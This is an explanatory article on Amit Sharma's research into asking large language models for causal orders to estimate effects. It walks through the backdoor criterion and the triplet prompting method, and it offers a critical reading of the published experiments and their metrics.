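# Amit Sharma's work on using language models to find causal order and estimate effects

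## Causal graphs, effect estimates and the first experiments with language models

Amit Sharma is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India who works on causal inference, the study of how to determine whether one thing causes another and how strong the effect is. He and his colleague Emre Kıcıman created DoWhy, an open-source library for causal analysis, and introduced it on Microsoft Research's *News & features* pages.

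Since 2023, Sharma and a group of co-authors have proposed asking large language models for a causal order, a ranking of the variables in which every cause comes before its effects, and leaving the finer detail to data. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of the idea. Their argument relies on standard concepts from causal inference, which a small medical example can explain.

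### The Cancer network

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect, with no loops. The example comes from a textbook by Kevin Korb and Ann Nicholson, whose companion site, Bayesian Intelligence, lists it as a network for diagnosing lung cancer. It has five variables and four arrows:

- Pollution → Cancer
- Smoker → Cancer
- Cancer → X-ray (a positive X-ray)
- Cancer → Dyspnoea (shortness of breath)

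Pollution directly causes Cancer. It causes Dyspnoea only indirectly, through Cancer.

An analyst usually wants a number as well as a picture. The average causal effect is the average change in an outcome $Y$ when someone sets a treatment variable $T$ to one value rather than another:

$$\text{ACE} = E[Y \mid do(T=t)] - E[Y \mid do(T=t')]$$

The $do$ marks an outside intervention. Setting everyone's $T$ to $t$ differs from selecting the people whose $T$ is already $t$, and the two can give very different answers.

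Neither the X-ray result nor shortness of breath causes the other. In an example with invented numbers, one patient in ten has cancer. The X-ray is positive for 90% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without, and 60% of patients with cancer and 30% of those without are short of breath. Then 40% of patients with a positive X-ray are short of breath, compared with about 30% of those with a negative one. This gap of about ten points is entirely due to confounding, because cancer makes both a positive X-ray and shortness of breath more likely.

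The remedy is to compare like with like. Among patients with cancer, 60% are short of breath whatever the X-ray shows; among the rest, 30% are. The adjustment formula averages such comparisons over a set of variables $Z$, weighting each by how common it is:

$$E[Y \mid do(T=t)] = \sum_z P(Z=z)\, E[Y \mid T=t, Z=z]$$

With Cancer as $Z$, this gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33 for a positive X-ray and 0.33 for a negative one, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

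Judea Pearl's backdoor criterion is a sufficient test for choosing the variables in $Z$, and a set that passes it is called an adjustment set. $Z$ must contain nothing that the treatment affects, and it must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks a path that runs through it. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, as the arrows from Pollution and Smoker do at Cancer. A path through such a variable is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens it.

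No arrow enters Pollution, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for anything when estimating its effect on Dyspnoea. Holding Cancer fixed would be a mistake because it would remove the effect being estimated. The choice of what to adjust for therefore depends on the graph, and a wrong graph can make an estimate wrong however good the data are. An unmeasured common cause can also make an estimate wrong, and Vashishtha and colleagues assume that there are none when they connect causal order to effect estimates.

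### Why data leave some arrows undirected

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer all or part of the graph from data. It cannot work with only two variables and no further assumptions. For example, a table showing that smokers get more cancer fits Smoker → Cancer and Cancer → Smoker equally well.

More variables can help determine the direction of arrows, because different graphs imply different patterns of statistical independence. In the Cancer network, Pollution and Smoker are unrelated across the whole population but related among cancer patients, because pollution is a more likely explanation if a patient never smoked. This pattern arises only if both arrows point into Cancer, so it fixes their direction. The other two arrows must then point out of Cancer. If X-ray pointed into Cancer, for example, X-ray and Pollution would be unrelated, but they are related.

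With unlimited data, this particular network can be recovered in full. If Smoker is removed from the records, four variables remain, and no two arrows point into the same variable. Cancer might cause all three others, or any one of the three might cause Cancer, which then causes the other two. These four graphs imply exactly the same independences, so testing for independence can't distinguish them, however much data there is, and all three links stay undirected. Assumptions about the form of the equations sometimes make it possible to tell the graphs apart (linear relations with non-Gaussian noise are the classic case), but with linear relations and Gaussian noise they can remain indistinguishable.

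Discovery algorithms come in two main families. PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is constraint-based. It starts with every pair of variables linked and deletes a link if the pair is independent when some other variables are held fixed. It then orients the links whose direction follows from head-to-head patterns, where two arrows point into the same variable, and leaves the rest undirected. Its weakness is that it relies on a long series of yes-or-no tests, so on a small sample one early mistake spreads into later steps.

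CaMML, a score-based method, searches over whole graphs and scores each by the length of the shortest message that could encode both the graph and the data. An extra arrow must therefore improve the fit enough to justify the added length. Graphs that imply the same independences still fit the data equally well, but an analyst can incorporate expert opinion by giving worse scores to graphs that contradict it.

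Either way, someone who knows the subject has to supply the information missing from the data. On Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast in 2023, Kıcıman said that classical algorithms usually narrow the possibilities to some plausible relationships, and a human then specifies which way the remaining ones run. Language models interested him because they made this subject knowledge available to a program for the first time.

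### Asking a language model

Sharma was sceptical at first. He recalled on the podcast that he had been "quite smug" about ChatGPT in December 2022, because causal claims need evidence from interventions and a language model learns only from text. He asked it whether smoking causes lung cancer, and then whether lung cancer causes smoking. It answered both correctly, so he tried more textbook examples.

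Sharma and three co-authors, including Kıcıman and Ness, posted *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* in 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in August 2024. The main test used the Tübingen benchmark, which has 108 pairs of variables from many fields, each labelled to show which one causes the other. One pair is the age of an abalone and the weight of its shell; another is cement and the strength of concrete. Statistical methods infer the direction from measurements of the variables, but the language model received only their names and a question.

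The wording of the prompt had a considerable effect on accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 81% when asked two yes-or-no questions per pair ("does changing A cause a change in B?" and the reverse). Adding a sentence that told the model it was a helpful assistant for causal reasoning raised the score to 86%. A single question that offered both directions as options and asked for step-by-step work gave 89%. With that last prompt, GPT-4 scored 96%, or 97% after a weighting that stops similar pairs from counting several times. The best earlier method scored 83%. The abstract reports a 13-point gain alongside the 97%, but that gain is the difference between the unweighted figures, 96% and 83%. Most of the older, smaller models scored about 50%, which is chance level.

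This compared two different tasks, as Kıcıman acknowledged. He did not expect the model to find the cause of a phenomenon that nobody had studied or named. Because GPT-4 could complete a quarter of the benchmark's rows from memory, the team collected 67 new pairs from books published after the models' training cutoff. GPT-4 got 98.5% of those right. It could not have done this by simply copying the benchmark, but it may still have relied on recall, because a book from 2022 mostly describes causes that people had already written about.

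The models made few errors, but some were odd. GPT-3.5 correctly chose an abalone's age as the cause of its length, but wrongly chose its diameter as the cause of its age. On one pair of variables from a dataset about nerve pain, it argued for the correct direction and then gave the opposite answer. Some errors came from vague questions, such as one about ozone and radiation. In the stratosphere, less ozone lets more radiation through, whereas at street level sunlight helps to form ozone. The benchmark question was about ozone at street level, and the model switched to the right answer once the researchers explained this. Kıcıman and colleagues concluded that it is "not prudent to trust LLMs alone" in critical decisions.

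### The "causal parrots" objection

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly but deny that this makes them causal. In their example, a scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places. A model trained on an encyclopedia article that states this result learns it without making the inference, and it picks up false statements in the same way.

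By a known theorem, observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. Text can get around this limit because the data can include those assumptions. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only when the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They concede that they cannot prove this, because a proof would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that reciting them was optimal, which they call infeasible "or at least fiendishly difficult".

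In one experiment, they asked about every pair of variables in the Cancer network, in both directions and in five wordings (100 questions in all), and counted missing, extra and reversed arrows. GPT-3 averaged 7.0 errors and GPT-4 7.4, while a graph with no arrows would have had 4. When they instead matched each question to the most similar statement in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, they got the link from smoking to cancer right in all five wordings, because ConceptNet contains it word for word.

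They also replied directly to the Tübingen result. The benchmark's makers do not guarantee that every label is correct, and some pairs are peculiar, such as the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk. They argue that high accuracy on such a list is not evidence of causal inference.

This seems right as a point about reasoning, or at least nobody in the exchange refuted it. It is a weaker objection to the use Sharma had in mind, because a doctor who helps draw a causal graph also mostly repeats things learned from books, and the analyst's concern is whether those things are true. Kıcıman and colleagues do not expect a model to build graphs about concepts absent from its training text, while Zečević and colleagues accept that models can give learning and inference a "head start". AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 2* (2024) lists both Sharma and Zečević among the organisers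 of a workshop called "Are Large Language Models Simply Causal Parrots?"

On the podcast, Sharma described a modest role for the models. He said existing tools estimate effects well once someone has a graph, but building the graph takes so much expert time that many analyses never happen. A language model could read a system's documentation and propose a candidate graph for experts to correct. It could also suggest robustness checks, such as testing a variable that certainly does not affect the outcome, where a sound analysis should find an effect of zero. He thought the model's written explanations would help a specialist judge when to trust it, but admitted they might fool him and Kıcıman, who knew nothing about nerve pain.

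### From pairs to whole graphs

Much of the gap between 96% on the Tübingen pairs and seven errors on a five-variable network probably comes from the difference between the tasks. Every Tübingen pair has a causal link, so the model only has to choose its direction. To build a graph, it must also decide whether each pair has a link at all, which is much harder. Kıcıman and colleagues tested both tasks on the same nerve-pain graph. GPT-4 chose the right direction for 96% of the arrows known to exist. On a sample of 100 pairs, half with an arrow and half without, it found 58% of the true arrows, and 74% of the arrows it proposed were real. On a 12-variable graph of Arctic sea ice, it proposed 46 arrows, of which 29 matched the experts' 48. It still did better than the data-driven algorithms in the comparison.

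Pairwise prompts, which ask about two variables at a time, have two difficulties. The first is the number of questions, since the nerve-pain graph has 221 variables and therefore 24,310 pairs. The second would remain even if the model knew everything, because the right answer depends on which other variables are in the graph, and the prompt doesn't list them. For example, if an analyst asks whether pollution causes shortness of breath, "yes" is true. But an arrow from pollution to shortness of breath would be an error in the Cancer network, because the effect runs through Cancer. The same arrow would be correct if Cancer were not among the variables.

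Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, mainly from Microsoft Research India and the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, took up this problem in an October 2023 preprint, *Causal Inference Using LLM-Guided Discovery*. They already argued there that estimating effects requires only the causal order, and that experts can supply an order more easily than a graph. They then revised the paper heavily and renamed it. The new title includes the term "imperfect experts", which covers people as well as models, and the experiments include human annotators. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published that version in April 2025.

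## Why ask for an order instead of a graph

A causal order of the Cancer network has to put Pollution and Smoker before Cancer, and Cancer before X-ray and Dyspnoea, as in "Pollution, Smoker, Cancer, X-ray, Dyspnoea". Pollution and Smoker can come in either order because neither affects the other, and so can X-ray and Dyspnoea. The network therefore has four equally correct causal orders.

Vashishtha and colleagues score a proposed order by its topological divergence, a measure they take from a 2022 paper by Rolland and colleagues. It is the number of true arrows that the order points the wrong way:

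$$D_{top}(\hat{\pi}, A) = \sum_{i} \; \sum_{j:\, \hat{\pi}_i > \hat{\pi}_j} A_{ij}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the position of variable $i$ in the proposed order, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the true graph has an arrow from $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise. The divergence is the number of arrows the order contradicts, so the best value is 0. An order that puts Dyspnoea just ahead of Cancer but is otherwise right has a divergence of 1, because it contradicts only the arrow from Cancer to Dyspnoea.

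Most earlier work scores whole graphs by structural Hamming distance, the number of missing, extra and reversed arrows. The divergence of an order read off a graph is never greater than that graph's distance, because any true arrow the order contradicts must be missing from the graph or reversed in it. But the distance can be far larger than the divergence, and Sharma's group argues that the difference is mostly harmless mistakes.

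### How a perfect expert gets the graph wrong

Whether an arrow is correct depends on which other variables are in the graph, as with Pollution and Dyspnoea earlier, but the order of two variables does not. Smoking causes respiratory disease through lung damage, so smoking comes before the disease whether or not the list includes lung damage.

Vashishtha and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary perfect expert, who knows the entire true graph but answers questions about one pair at a time. The expert draws an arrow from A to B whenever A affects B, either directly or through variables that the question leaves out. On the Cancer network, this produces the four true arrows and four extra ones, from Pollution and Smoker to X-ray and Dyspnoea. Proposition 3.1 gives the general count. For each variable, take the number of variables it affects in any way (its descendants, $de$) and subtract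 the number it affects directly (its children, $ch$):

$$SHD = \sum_i \big(|de(X_i)| - |ch(X_i)|\big) = 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4$$

A graph with no arrows is also at distance 4 from the Cancer network, so by this measure a perfect expert does no better than someone who draws no arrows.

The expert's order is still right. Every extra arrow runs from a variable to one it affects, so any order that fits the true graph also fits the expert's graph, and the divergence is 0.

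To illustrate the gap, Vashishtha and colleagues sampled random graphs and compared each with other graphs at divergence 0. With six variables, the distance ranged from 0 to 14. They say a perfect expert might produce these graphs, but a perfect expert's distance is at most 10. Six variables make 15 pairs, five of which are neighbours in a causal order. Neighbours are either unrelated or directly linked, so at least these five pairs can never receive an extra arrow. The proposition doesn't depend on the simulation.

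*Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) arrives at the same structure from a different problem, which is how to find contradictions in a list of pairwise causal claims when the true graph is unknown. It shows that if effects along different paths never cancel exactly, a consistent list with arrows from A to B and from B to C must also have one from A to C. An expert who left out the four extra arrows would therefore contradict their other answers.

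The facts about which variable affects which stay the same when the list of variables changes, but an order keeps only part of this information. If A comes before B, it follows only that B does not affect A. For example, an order has to place Pollution before or after Smoker, even though no path connects them. Vashishtha and colleagues' statement that an order constrains some path to exist from Pollution to Dyspnoea is therefore too strong.

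*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) recommends giving discovery algorithms a language model's knowledge as constraints on either the order or the ancestors of each variable, but notes that algorithms that use these constraints are generally harder to design. Whether one variable is another's ancestor depends on chains of arrows across the whole graph, so an algorithm can't check it one variable at a time.

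### From an order to an effect estimate

Analysts can estimate effects from a correct causal order without the graph, provided there are no hidden confounders, because all the variables that come before the treatment in the order form a valid adjustment set (Proposition 3.2). The 2023 preprint listed this among its contributions, while the published paper calls it a known result.

The proof checks the two parts of the backdoor criterion:

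- The set must contain nothing that the treatment affects. It doesn't, because everything the treatment affects comes later in the order.
- The set must block every path that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Such a path goes through one of the treatment's direct causes, and all of these come earlier, so they are in the set. The path's arrow points out of that direct cause, which means that two arrows can't meet head to head there, and holding the cause fixed blocks the path.

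To estimate the effect of Cancer on Dyspnoea, the analyst adjusts for Pollution and Smoker under any of the four orders. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, cancer raises the rate of breathlessness from 30% to 60% in every combination of pollution and smoking, so the adjustment correctly gives an estimate of 30 percentage points. Someone with the full graph would see that this effect needs no adjustment.

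Drawing an arrow from each variable to every later one also shows why the order is enough. For the Cancer network, this gives ten arrows, including the four true ones. The six extra arrows put this graph at a distance of 6 from the true graph, but it still leads to correct estimates for every effect.

Statisticians had noticed this well before anyone asked language models causal questions. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, objected that Hamming distance does not reflect a graph's usefulness for causal inference, and proposed counting the pairs of variables for which a graph gives the wrong effect. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) points out that any graph containing all the true arrows gets a perfect score on this measure. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) extends the result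 to a family of such measures. In its most extreme case, the true graph has no arrows and the guess has every possible one, so the Hamming distance is at its maximum while the error in identifying effects is zero. The contribution of Sharma and his co-authors is to use this fact to decide what to ask an expert.

### Does divergence predict errors in the estimates?

Vashishtha and colleagues tested this on three small networks: Cancer, Asia (eight variables about respiratory illness) and Survey (six variables about people's choice of transport). In each network, they picked one outcome, estimated the effect of every other variable on it using various wrong graphs, and averaged the absolute errors.

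| Network | Held fixed | Varied | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | divergence 0 | distance 0, 2, 4 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Cancer | distance 2 | divergence 0, 1, 2 | 0.00, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Asia | divergence 0 | distance 0, 6, 10 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Asia | distance 3 | divergence 1, 2, 3 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.57 |
| Survey | divergence 0 | distance 0, 2, 4 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.03 |
| Survey | distance 2 | divergence 0, 1, 2 | 0.00, 0.25, 0.50 |

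The rows with divergence 0 mostly confirm Proposition 3.2. The other rows are more informative. In the Cancer network, two mistakes can produce no error or an average error of 0.50, depending on whether they put an effect before its cause, yet the Hamming distance is the same in both cases. Three values per row on three small networks are weak evidence for the "strong correlation" that the paper reports, but they are all consistent with it.

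Proposition 3.3 is a stronger, theoretical result that divergence is 0 if and only if the variables before each treatment in the order form a valid adjustment set for every later outcome. Proposition 3.2 covers one direction. For the other, suppose an order puts an effect ahead of its cause. When that cause is the treatment, the adjustment set includes a variable the treatment affects, which violates the backdoor criterion.

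"Valid" here means only that the set meets the criterion, and a set can fail it without biasing the estimate. Under the order "Pollution, Smoker, Dyspnoea, Cancer, X-ray", which has a divergence of 1, an analyst estimating the effect of Cancer on X-ray adjusts for Dyspnoea, which Cancer causes. This breaks the criterion, but the estimate is still 90 − 20 = 70 points because the X-ray result in the earlier example depends only on whether the patient has cancer. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl explain more generally on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* that adjusting for something that happens after the treatment is not always a mistake.

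Adjusting for the extra variable can still make the estimate less precise. The online textbook chapter *Neutral Controls* simulates 10,000 observations of a treatment with two separate effects, just as Cancer causes both X-ray and Dyspnoea. Adjusting for one effect while estimating the other barely changed the estimate (0.99 instead of 1.00) but raised the standard error from 0.02 to 0.05.

The wrong order leads to wrong estimates for two other effects. Because Dyspnoea comes before Cancer, the analyst concludes that cancer has no effect on breathing, when the true effect is 30 points. Dyspnoea also appears to affect the X-ray result, because Cancer now comes after Dyspnoea and is left out of the adjustment set. A positive divergence therefore leads to wrong estimates here, though not for every effect whose adjustment set breaks the criterion.

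### Hidden causes and unnecessary adjustment

Suppose an inherited lung weakness makes both cancer and breathlessness more likely, and nobody recorded it. The order of the five recorded variables is still correct and its divergence is still 0, but the estimated effect of Cancer on Dyspnoea is too high. A plain graph of the same variables has the same problem. But a graph, unlike an order, can include a special mark for a hidden common cause, and Jahn and Janzing collect this information for every pair.

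Adjusting for everything before the treatment can bias the estimate even when no hidden variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. The textbook chapter *Bad Controls* describes a recorded variable that precedes the treatment and has two hidden causes, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome. The variable is called a "collider" because the arrows from both causes point into it. Adjusting for it opens a path between the treatment and the outcome that was otherwise blocked, which biases the estimate.

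The 2023 preprint assumed only that no unobserved variable causes both treatment and outcome. This case satisfies that assumption, so the assumption as worded was too weak to guarantee the result. The published paper assumes that the graph has no unobserved variables, so the treatment's direct causes are in the adjustment set and block the path.

In an appendix, Vashishtha and colleagues reply that researchers in medicine and the social sciences routinely adjust for all pre-treatment variables. They cite a guide by Sauer and colleagues, who consider colliders of this kind probably rarer than ordinary confounders. They claim only that adjusting for everything is practical in many situations, not that it is always right. This is a fair defence of the method as common practice, but such colliders could still bias the estimates.

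The appendix also quotes a warning that adjusting for instrumental variables, which influence the outcome only through the treatment, can amplify bias. Pollution and Smoker are instrumental variables when Cancer is the treatment and Dyspnoea is the outcome. If the inherited weakness exists, adjusting for them removes harmless variation in who gets cancer, so a larger share of the remaining variation comes from that hidden cause. If it doesn't exist, adjusting for them only makes the estimate less precise.

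Vashishtha and colleagues used the Asia network to test how adjusting for extra variables affects an estimate, in this case the effect of lung cancer on breathlessness. They adjusted for smoking alone, then added a visit to Asia, and then added tuberculosis. The results agreed to two decimal places at every sample size from 250 to 10,000. But neither added variable influences lung cancer in that network, so the test left out the kind of variable most likely to reduce precision.

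They mention one possible refinement, the disjunctive cause criterion of VanderWeele and Shpitser, which keeps an earlier variable only if it causes the treatment, the outcome or both. An order alone isn't enough to apply this criterion because it doesn't show whether an earlier variable affects either one. The expert's pairwise answers do contain that information, which is a good reason to keep them after deriving the order.

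Some questions can't be answered with average effects alone. A doctor might ask whether a particular patient with cancer and shortness of breath would be breathing normally without the cancer. Answering such a counterfactual question requires an equation for each variable with its direct causes as inputs, and an order doesn't identify those causes. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using the order as a constraint and letting a discovery algorithm find the rest of the graph from data.

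### Is an order easier for people to give?

The published paper mostly describes order as more "stable", which is a safer claim than the preprint's claim that experts find order easier to provide. A question with a well-defined answer can still be hard to answer, and Proposition 3.1 doesn't show how hard it is to provide an order, because it assumes an expert who already knows everything.

Jahn and Janzing write that people find pairs easier to judge than whole graphs, citing *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, 2025). In that study, online participants described how everyday objects work. One group drew causal graphs of the parts. The other answered questions about two parts at a time, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still give light if someone removed the outlet. The researchers told this second group to count indirect effects,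 so its questions were close to those an analyst would ask to build an order.

With four kinds of lamp, the participants who answered questions found 75% of the true links, compared with 54% for those who drew graphs. They also reported more false links (18% of the possible ones, against 12%). On a standard measure of how well people tell true links from false ones, they scored higher for all four lamps. A second experiment used ten objects, most of them more complicated, including a bicycle and a toilet. The participants who answered questions again did better on average, finding 54% of the true links against 29%, but the difference in how well the two groups told true links from false ones was significant for only three of the ten objects.

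This is only indirect evidence for order. Tatlidil and colleagues never scored an order. They took the pairwise answers, generally removed a direct link wherever an indirect route existed, and compared the resulting graph with the true one. They also measured accuracy but not effort, and the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, which they admit can be laborious. They guess that the questions helped by making people consider every pair, including links they would otherwise have overlooked. Asking systematically would have that advantage whether the analyst then builds an order or a graph.

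The wording of the question may also matter. Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, found that people's causal judgements changed substantially with the type of question. When participants reasoned from effect to cause, cues that the cause came first helped considerably. Questions about order might benefit from such cues, but none of these experiments asked the same people for both an order and a graph of the same variables.

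## Getting an order from a model that makes mistakes

A perfect expert's answers about pairs of variables always yield a correct order, but an imperfect expert's may yield no order at all. Suppose a model is asked three separate questions about the Cancer network and answers that smoking causes cancer, that cancer causes a positive X-ray, and that a positive X-ray causes smoking. These answers form a loop. Each variable is caused by another, so none can come first. There is therefore no order, and its topological divergence is undefined.

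Vashishtha and colleagues had this problem mostly on larger networks. Their hardest case from the standard benchmarks was Child, a 20-variable, 25-arrow model of congenital heart disease in babies. When they asked GPT-4 about each of the 190 pairs, its answers contained more than 10,000 loops, even though they had told it in the prompt that the graph was sparse and loop-free and that it could answer "no relationship" if it was unsure.

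The number of loops is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. If 20 variables are in a correct order, with an arrow from each one to every later one, reversing just the arrow from the first to the last creates 987 loops of five variables or fewer. The structural Hamming distance, which counts missing, extra and reversed arrows, is more informative here. GPT-4's graph had a distance of 148. Since only 25 arrows can be missing or reversed, at least 123 of those errors were extra arrows.

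More context helped only a little. GPT-3.5 started at a distance of 177 on Child. Showing it all its earlier answers reduced this to 139, while showing it only those about neighbouring variables reduced it to 167. Adding worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning brought it to 138. Hundreds of loops remained in every case.

### Asking about three variables at a time

Vashishtha and colleagues' solution is the triplet prompt, which asks the model for a loop-free graph over three variables. For a network of 20 variables, the method works as follows:

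1. The analyst lists every set of three variables, which makes 1,140 triplets.
2. For each triplet, the model receives the subject of the graph, the three names and a short description of each. It returns the arrows it would draw among them.
3. Each pair of variables appears in 18 triplets, once with each of the other variables. It therefore gets 18 votes, each for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow, and the most common answer wins.
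4. If the vote is tied, a stronger and more expensive expert decides. In most of the experiments this was GPT-4.
5. If the combined graph still contains loops, the analyst removes the arrows with the most divided votes.
6. The analyst reads the causal order off the remaining graph.

Step 5 measures disagreement by entropy, where $p_k$ is the share of votes for option $k$:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

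A vote of 16-1-1 has an entropy of 0.61 bits and a vote of 10-5-3 has 1.42, close to the maximum of 1.58 for an even split. The second arrow would therefore go first. The cut-off is the mean entropy of all the arrows. (One sentence in the paper has the rule backwards and prunes arrows *below* the mean, which would delete the most certain ones. This is presumably a slip, because the sentence before it gives the sensible version.)

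Triplet prompts do little to separate direct from indirect effects. The third variable can show that an effect is indirect, but the vote across triplets usually restores the direct arrow. For example, a good expert given Pollution, Cancer and Dyspnoea will leave out the arrow from Pollution to Dyspnoea. The same pair also appears with Smoker and with X-ray, and in those two triplets the arrow is correct, so it wins by two votes to one. Even a perfect expert would end up with the same four extra arrows as with pairwise prompts. In a 20-variable network, an effect that runs through a single intermediate variable would keep its arrow by 17 votes to 1. Any advantage for the order therefore has to come from fewer wrong directions.

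As expected, asking about larger groups of variables reduced the number of extra arrows. On three networks, asking GPT-3.5 about four variables at a time cut the distance roughly in half (from 14 to 6 on Asia, for example), but the divergence stayed the same on Asia and rose by 1 on the other two. Vashishtha and colleagues kept to triplets, which is consistent with their view that the order is what matters.

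### How much of the improvement comes from removing loops?

All these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. On five networks of five to eight variables, GPT-3.5's triplet answers produced no loops, and the resulting orders had a divergence of 0 or 1. Basic pairwise prompts led to loops in two of the five networks and to a divergence of 3 on the Survey network. They did better than triplets on the Cancer network, where they gave a correct order and the triplet answers got one arrow wrong.

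The method is most needed for the larger networks. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on Child and on a 22-variable part of the nerve-pain graph, which also has 25 arrows. The loop counts are lower bounds because the researchers counted only short loops.

| Network | Method | Distance | Loops | Divergence | Isolated nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Pairwise, basic | 177 | over 3,000 | undefined | 0 |
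| Child | Pairwise, step by step | 138 | over 500 | undefined | 0 |
| Child | Triplets | 138 | 391 | undefined | 0 |
| Child | Triplets, loops removed | 28 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Nerve pain | Pairwise, basic | 212 | over 5,000 | undefined | 0 |
| Nerve pain | Pairwise, step by step | 64 | 5 | undefined | 0 |
| Nerve pain | Triplets | 151 | 772 | undefined | 0 |
| Nerve pain | Triplets, loops removed | 24 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

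Before loop removal, the triplet method's graph for Child was no closer to the true graph than the best pairwise prompt's, and its nerve-pain graph was much further from the truth than the pairwise one. Nearly all of the improvement came from step 5. In their main comparison, Vashishtha and colleagues compared cleaned triplet graphs with pairwise graphs that still had loops, and they report no pairwise result after the same cleaning.

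One practical reason for this is that a single answer per pair leaves no disagreement to measure. But an analyst could ask each pairwise question several times, or in several wordings, and measure how much the answers differ. The step-by-step prompt left only five known loops in the nerve-pain graph, so light cleaning might have been enough there. Without a test of loop removal on the pairwise answers, it is unclear whether the better results came from the triplets or from the loop removal.

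The distances after cleaning are also less impressive than they look, because a graph with no arrows would be 25 away from either network. The cleaned triplet graphs were 28 and 24 away.

### Variables without a place in the order

Removing loops left 10 of the 20 variables in Child isolated, with no arrows and so no place in the order. (The main results table gives this number as 0, but two tables in the appendix give 10.) Loop removal also isolated 13 of the 22 variables in the nerve-pain graph.

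This makes the divergence look better than it should, because an order can't contradict an arrow if the variable at either end is missing from the order. A method that placed no variables at all would get a perfect score of 0.

Both networks are connected, so ten isolated variables exclude at least ten true arrows from the comparison. The order for Child could therefore have contradicted at most 15 of the 25 arrows, and it contradicted one. On the nerve-pain graph, the order could have contradicted at most 12 and contradicted three. Guessing would probably do worse if the number of remaining arrows is near those limits, but these results only describe the part of each network left after the cleaning. GPT-4 did better with triplets on Child, with the same divergence of 1 but six isolated variables instead of ten.

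Vashishtha and colleagues accept that an isolated node is an error when the true graph is connected, but they prefer it to a wrong order, which could mislead a discovery algorithm later. That is reasonable when the analyst has data to place the node. It works less well for someone who wants to estimate effects directly from the order. If the treatment is isolated, the analyst doesn't know what to adjust for. If a common cause is isolated, it drops out of the adjustment set and the estimate is biased.

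They also interpret isolated nodes as variables whose order the model could not determine. But the table suggests that the cleaning rule discarded the model's answers about these variables, since GPT-3.5 had linked every variable to at least one other before the cleaning. The rule cuts arrows by comparing them with an average, so it can remove arrows that aren't part of any loop.

### Smaller models and other ways of asking

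Vashishtha and colleagues also tested two much smaller models, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 8B, while GPT-4 still broke ties. They describe the triplet method as robust because these models produced no loops and came closer to the true graphs than GPT-4 did with pairwise prompts. On Child, the distances were 69 for Phi-3, 129 for Llama-3, and 148 for GPT-4 with pairwise prompts.

The orders for Child were poor. Phi-3's order reversed 17 of the 25 arrows and Llama-3's reversed 12, while a random order would reverse 12.5 on average. Neither model left any nodes isolated on Child, so the divergence covers the whole network. By this measure, which Vashishtha and colleagues themselves recommend, the method failed on Child with both models. It did better on the eight-variable Asia network, where Phi-3 reversed no arrows (with one variable isolated) and Llama-3 reversed two.

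They also compared triplets with a breadth-first method from another research group, which goes through the variables and asks the model what each one causes. This needs far fewer questions. They conclude that it is less accurate, but with GPT-4 the results are mixed:

| Network | Breadth-first: divergence | Breadth-first: distance | Triplets: divergence | Triplets: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
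| Asia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Alzheimer's | 0 | 34 | 4 | 23 |
| Child | 11 | 30 | 1 | 24 |

The triplet method does much better on the Child network, but that is also where it left out six variables. On the 11-variable Alzheimer's network, the method that takes less compute gave a correct order and the triplet method did not.

### Human annotators

Fifteen people with undergraduate training in science or engineering, but none in causality, answered the same kinds of questions about four small networks. Three people worked on each network, and nobody saw the same network in both formats. With pairwise questions, their answers formed loops on Survey and on a seven-variable version of Asia. With triplets there were no loops, and the average distance fell on all four networks:

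- Earthquake: from 4.67 to 1.67
- Survey: from 6.33 to 3.67
- Cancer: from 4.33 to 3.67
- Modified Asia: from 11.67 to 11.33

However, when votes in the triplet group tied, the researchers took the answer from the true graph. The graph stood in for a specialist, because they wanted to estimate an upper bound on human performance. In a five-variable network each pair gets only three votes, so a three-way tie is quite possible, and ties are most likely on the pairs that people find hardest. The pairwise group got no such help on its hard pairs. The study shows that untrained people can use the triplet format, but it isn't a fair test of whether triplets are better.

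### The cost of more questions

The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of variables. A network of 100 variables has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets, so the triplet method requires about 33 times as many questions. Vashishtha and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the triplet method would cost \$55, compared with \$574 for pairwise prompts.

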